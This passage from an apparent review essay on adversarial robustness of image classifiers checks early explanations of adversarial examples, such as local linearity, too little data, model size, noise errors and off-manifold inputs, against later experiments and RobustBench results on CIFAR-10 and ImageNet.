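On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method raised a linear classifier's error to 99.9% and a neural network's to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this one-step attack as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. If networks do behave this way, one step should work about as well as many steps at the same ε, but they did not compare the two.

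Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues made that comparison in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained the same network further on adversarial examples and attacked it again.

| Network | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 7 PGD steps | Accuracy after 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
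| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

One step did only about 60% as much damage as twenty steps on the ordinary network, but nearly as much on the fine-tuned network. The prediction therefore held best for the networks that had been made robust, the opposite of what one would expect if near-linear behaviour were the weakness.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

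γ = max over δ within the budget of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

During adversarial training at 8/255, γ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Networks trained against a weak attack can learn a loss surface so irregular that the gradient at the starting image doesn't give an attack a useful direction. These networks appear robust to attacks with few steps but fail under attacks with more steps.

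### Do more non-linear models resist?

Goodfellow and colleagues also expected models with a more non-linear response to resist attack. Their evidence came from a radial basis function network, whose confidence is high only near points it has learned. On attacked MNIST digits, its error rate was 55.4%, compared with 89.4% for the neural network, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. However, the attack took a single step along the gradient, so it was weakest against the non-linear models that were expected to resist it. Deeper networks with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist the attack fitted their training data poorly.

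Later attempts to support the idea have not succeeded. A 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes. RobustBench lists one such network with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger combination of attacks. It also cites an evaluation that reduced the robust accuracy of another network with this defence to 0.16%.

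Making the loss straighter worked much better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss around an input by a quadratic function. Let g be the length of its gradient, ν its largest curvature and c the rise in loss needed to change the answer. The smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation is then at least

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g = c = 1, this distance falls from 1 with no curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12, so an input can be much easier to attack than its gradient alone suggests.

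"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" tested whether straightening causes robustness or is a by-product of adversarial training by training networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Most of the gain survived stronger attacks, with RobustBench listing the wider network at 38.50%.

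Qin and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on both γ and the size of the gradient's effect. Their best CIFAR-10 network scored 52.81% under the strongest attack they tried, and it scores 52.84% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 49.79% in their tests. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the method reached 47%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as the reverse of Goodfellow's explanation. I think the conflict is partly verbal, because Goodfellow's argument is about the model's score and these measurements are mostly about its loss. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 5 for the right class, a score below 0 is a mistake, and an attacker can lower the score by 10. The score falls linearly, but the loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.007 to 5.007, while the gradient at the starting point predicts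 a rise to only 0.074. So γ, the gap between the actual and predicted loss, is about 4.9 even though the model is linear.

A straight loss is safe for a simple reason. Loss can't be negative, so if it is small at x and nearly straight, it can't be steep, or it would drop below zero on the side away from the attack. Working this through gives

L(x + δ) ≤ 2 · ( L(x) + γ )

for every δ within the budget. Low loss and low γ are therefore enough for robustness, which fits the success of both penalties. Steep, nearly linear scores can still be what lets an attacker in. But the practical advice that followed from the explanation, to build more non-linear models, was wrong for the networks people actually train.

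Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier makes the same mistakes as a neural network on attacked MNIST digits, as it should if networks all resemble the linear classifier for the task. When both were wrong, the linear classifier gave the neural network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the resemblance does not extend to large photographs.

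### Would more data help?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, made the clearest prediction of any in this field. They studied two classes of normally distributed inputs with d values each, set up so that a single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The number of examples n needed for robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget ε satisfies

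c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning method, so no cleverer algorithm gets round it. Quadrupling the number of input values roughly doubles the examples needed for robustness and leaves the number needed for ordinary accuracy at one.

They saw the same gap on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They suggested that the data set might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

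"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also predicted an exception to the claim in its title. If every input value is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, a model that first rounds each value needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy. Adding a rounding layer to MNIST networks sharply reduced the data they needed for robustness.

A year later, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested the main prediction in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They reasoned that a robust model must give the same answer around each input, which one can check without knowing the right answer. They proved that in Schmidt's task, unlabelled examples can supply the extra data that robustness requires. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many inputs as the guarantee for labelled data, but that factor doesn't grow with d.

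"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection of tiny photographs to CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary network, and trained a robust network on everything. The robust network's accuracy was 62.5% under the paper's strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, against 55.4% for the best earlier method. On SVHN, adding 531,000 extra images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels added at most one more point, so nearly all the benefit came from the images.

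In a control experiment, ordinary training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% accuracy on unmodified images and 0% under attack. Extra data helped only networks that were also trained against attacks, which limits the data explanation.

### From collected images to generated ones

Real images that resemble CIFAR-10 are scarce, so researchers turned to image generators. RobustBench has results for networks of three sizes, all under strong attacks at 8/255. Each row comes from one paper, so comparisons along a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column, where training recipes also changed.

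| Extra training images | ResNet-18 type, about 11 million weights | WideResNet-28-10, about 37 million | WideResNet-70-16, about 267 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.14% |
| Real images (2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million from a newer type of generator (2023) | – | 67.31% (20 million) | 70.69% (50 million) |

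Going from one million generated images to 100 million added only 2 to 3 points. Using 50 million better images added more than 4 points in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023). The quality of the extra images seems to matter at least as much as their number. The theory doesn't cover differences in quality, because its extra examples always come from the true distribution.

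The current leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on 300 million generated images and scores 73.71%. Mądry's original network scores 44.04% on the same kind of test. This gain of almost 30 points over about seven years is the strongest confirmation of any prediction from the older explanations, though larger networks and better training recipes account for part of it.

Progress has since slowed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a stronger attack has lowered that model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was built from.

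The most robust CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% robust accuracy, despite training on 50 million generated images. Robust models also lose more accuracy on unattacked images for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. In Bunzel's comparison, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 6 on CIFAR-10.

### Would larger networks help?

Mądry and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that robust networks need more capacity. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned this into a theorem. A model with p weights that fits n noisy examples with d input values more closely than the noise allows must, under mild conditions on the data and the weights, have a steepest slope of at least about

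√(nd / p)

A model can fit n examples with roughly n weights, but it needs about nd weights to fit them smoothly, where d is the dimension of the data. "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", which derives this law, compares it with Mądry's MNIST results, in which robust accuracy had jumped once networks reached a few hundred thousand weights. Those results were already known, so the comparison did not test a prediction. The paper also predicts, in an estimate it calls speculative, that a robust ImageNet model would need roughly 10 to 100 billion weights.

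The estimate depends almost entirely on the value used for d. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million photographs. If d is the number of values in each photograph, 150,528, then nd is about 190 billion. If d is the intrinsic dimension, which is 43 at the top of Pope and colleagues' range, then nd is about 55 million, and many ordinary networks have more parameters than that.

Larger networks have done better, as the law would suggest. In the CIFAR-10 table, going from 11 million to 267 million weights added about 7.5 points with either 1 million or 100 million generated images. The same trend holds on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about a billion weights on roughly a billion web images and beat the previous record at 4/255 by 11.4 points. That model has a tenth of the weights in the law's lowest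 estimate, so networks became considerably robust well below the predicted size.

None of this refutes the law, which only limits how smooth a model of a given size can be and doesn't imply that a large model will be robust. The limit also applies to the model's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any photograph, where it wouldn't make the model easier to attack. But the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues clearly wasn't held back by its size, because it fitted its training images under attack and failed on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that some earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data.

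### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that small adversarial perturbations should surprise nobody who has seen how networks handle random noise. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and the network gives a wrong answer for a share μ of noisy copies of the image, where the noise has standard deviation σ in every value. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest wrong answer is then

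distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the distance is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a typical length of about 5.5, so a network that withstands the noise 99% of the time has an error 24 times closer. Reducing the noise errors to 1 in 100,000 increases the distance only to 0.43.

For each model, the formula uses errors under random noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. Attacks can then measure that distance, so the prediction can turn out wrong. On the image networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distances found by PGD were close to the predicted ones. The formula explains why an error is close by, given that the network makes errors in noise, but not why the network makes those errors.

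Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for smoothed classifiers, which answer by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change it. This matches the earlier expression, since p = 1 − μ, but it is a guarantee and doesn't require a flat boundary. Carmon and colleagues used this result with σ = 0.25 and found that adding unlabelled images raised certified ℓ2 accuracy by about 5 points.

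The formula also explains why training on random noise did not protect networks in a 2014 experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. Under attacks of the same size, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, about the same as the 89.4% without noise. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.25 on a digit has an ℓ2 length of 7. If a flat boundary were at that distance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would cause an error about once in 10¹⁷² tries, so training on noisy digits could not show whether the boundary was far enough away.

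### Off the data manifold, and on it

Another early idea was that adversarial examples lie off the thin sheet, or manifold, of natural images, where a network has had no training. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their models behaved sensibly only on a thin manifold around the training data. If so, a model that has learned what real data look like should resist attack. They tested a generative model of this kind on MNIST, and its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% under the one-step attack.

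Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the idea more directly. To get data with a known manifold, they made pictures of letters from a set of fonts and a few transformations. For other data sets, they approximated the manifold with an image generator. They could then search for errors by changing the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, which kept every candidate on the manifold.

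Ordinary attacks did leave the manifold, as the explanation implies, but the search restricted to the manifold also found adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold examples as ordinary test errors that an attacker has looked for, and training on them improved accuracy on new images. Training against ordinary attacks addressed a different problem. The explanation therefore correctly described the examples that pixel attacks typically produce, but it was wrong as a general account. This agrees with what Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres.

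### Six hypotheses under one attack

Most of these tests examined one explanation each, using different networks and data. In 2020, Li and colleagues tried to compare several explanations under similar conditions, changing one suspected factor in each experiment.

To test the role of linearity, they trained fully connected MNIST networks with different penalties on the weights. The curves of accuracy under attack crossed repeatedly, so they drew no conclusion about accuracy, but networks with smaller weights were less confident in their mistakes. To test the requirement that probabilities add up to one, they replaced the usual output layer with ten independent yes-or-no outputs. This lowered confidence, and it improved accuracy for attacks of size below about 0.1 but reduced it for larger ones. When they removed both factors by using output units that respond only near learned points, accuracy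 under attack was higher and confidence was lower.

A fourth experiment removed CIFAR-10 images that ten small networks had all misclassified. A larger network trained on the remaining images was more robust than one trained on the full set or on a set with the same number of images removed at random, but it lost a little ordinary accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that memorising odd examples harms robustness. In a fifth experiment, robustness on MNIST fell as the number of digit classes rose from two to ten, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000.

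The last experiment varied the distance between classes relative to the spread within them. All three data sets had 11 classes with 1,000 training images each. Robustness was lowest when the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, higher when they were ordinary ImageNet categories, and highest when they were random images whose pixels all fell in one of 11 brightness bands. Overlapping the bands reduced robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that geometry is the more direct cause of vulnerability, while factors such as the output layer mainly make wrong answers more confident.

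Their design is better than most because it makes factors worse as well as better. Its weak point is the one-step attack, which they chose because a strong attack would have driven every network's accuracy towards zero and hidden the differences. But the one-step attack left the ordinary ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with 38.0% accuracy, when its real accuracy under attack was 0.2%. A gap of that size can easily come from how well one gradient step works on each network. This applies especially to the output units that respond only near learned points, because their gradients are tiny elsewhere. The weight penalty also made the networks' weights smaller without making their response less linear.

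The brightness bands are also less safe than they look, because each is 24 steps wide or slightly less, and moving every pixel by about 12 steps carries a typical image halfway to the next class. The ranking by geometry is plausible and fits the later finding that radiology images, whose classes lie closer together, are more vulnerable. The ranking still needs to be repeated with an attack that doesn't depend on the network's shape.

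| Prediction | Date | Test | Result | Conditions in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity: one step does nearly as much damage as many | 2014 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018 | 38.0% accuracy after one step, 0.2% after twenty | Adversarially trained networks (61.0% and 56.9%) |
| Local linearity: more non-linear models resist | 2014 | Radial basis networks, 2014; curvature and linearity penalties, 2018–2019; k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | Straighter losses made networks more robust; k-Winners-Take-All fell to 7.40% | One small MNIST model under a one-step attack |
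| Too little data: more examples raise robust accuracy | 2018 | Carmon and colleagues, 2019; generated images, 2021–2024 | From 44.04% to 73.71% on CIFAR-10, with larger networks as well | Adversarial training only; ordinary training stayed at 0% |
| Model size: a smooth fit needs about nd weights | 2021 | Networks of 11 to 267 million weights on CIFAR-10; about a billion on ImageNet | Larger networks were more robust, well below the size estimated for ImageNet | Direction of the effect, when training data were plentiful |
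| Errors in noise: noise errors give the distance to the nearest mistake | 2019 | Ford and colleagues, 2019; Cohen and colleagues' proof, 2019 | Measured distances lay close to the formula | ℓ2 attacks and nearly flat boundaries; guaranteed for smoothed classifiers |
| Off-manifold: adversarial examples lie off the sheet of natural images | 2014 | Generative model, 2014; Stutz and colleagues, 2018 | The generative model failed; examples also exist on the manifold | Examples from ordinary pixel attacks |
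| Class geometry: robustness rises with the distance between classes relative to their spread | 2020 | Li and colleagues, 2020 | Three data sets ranked as expected | One-step attacks on 11-class data |
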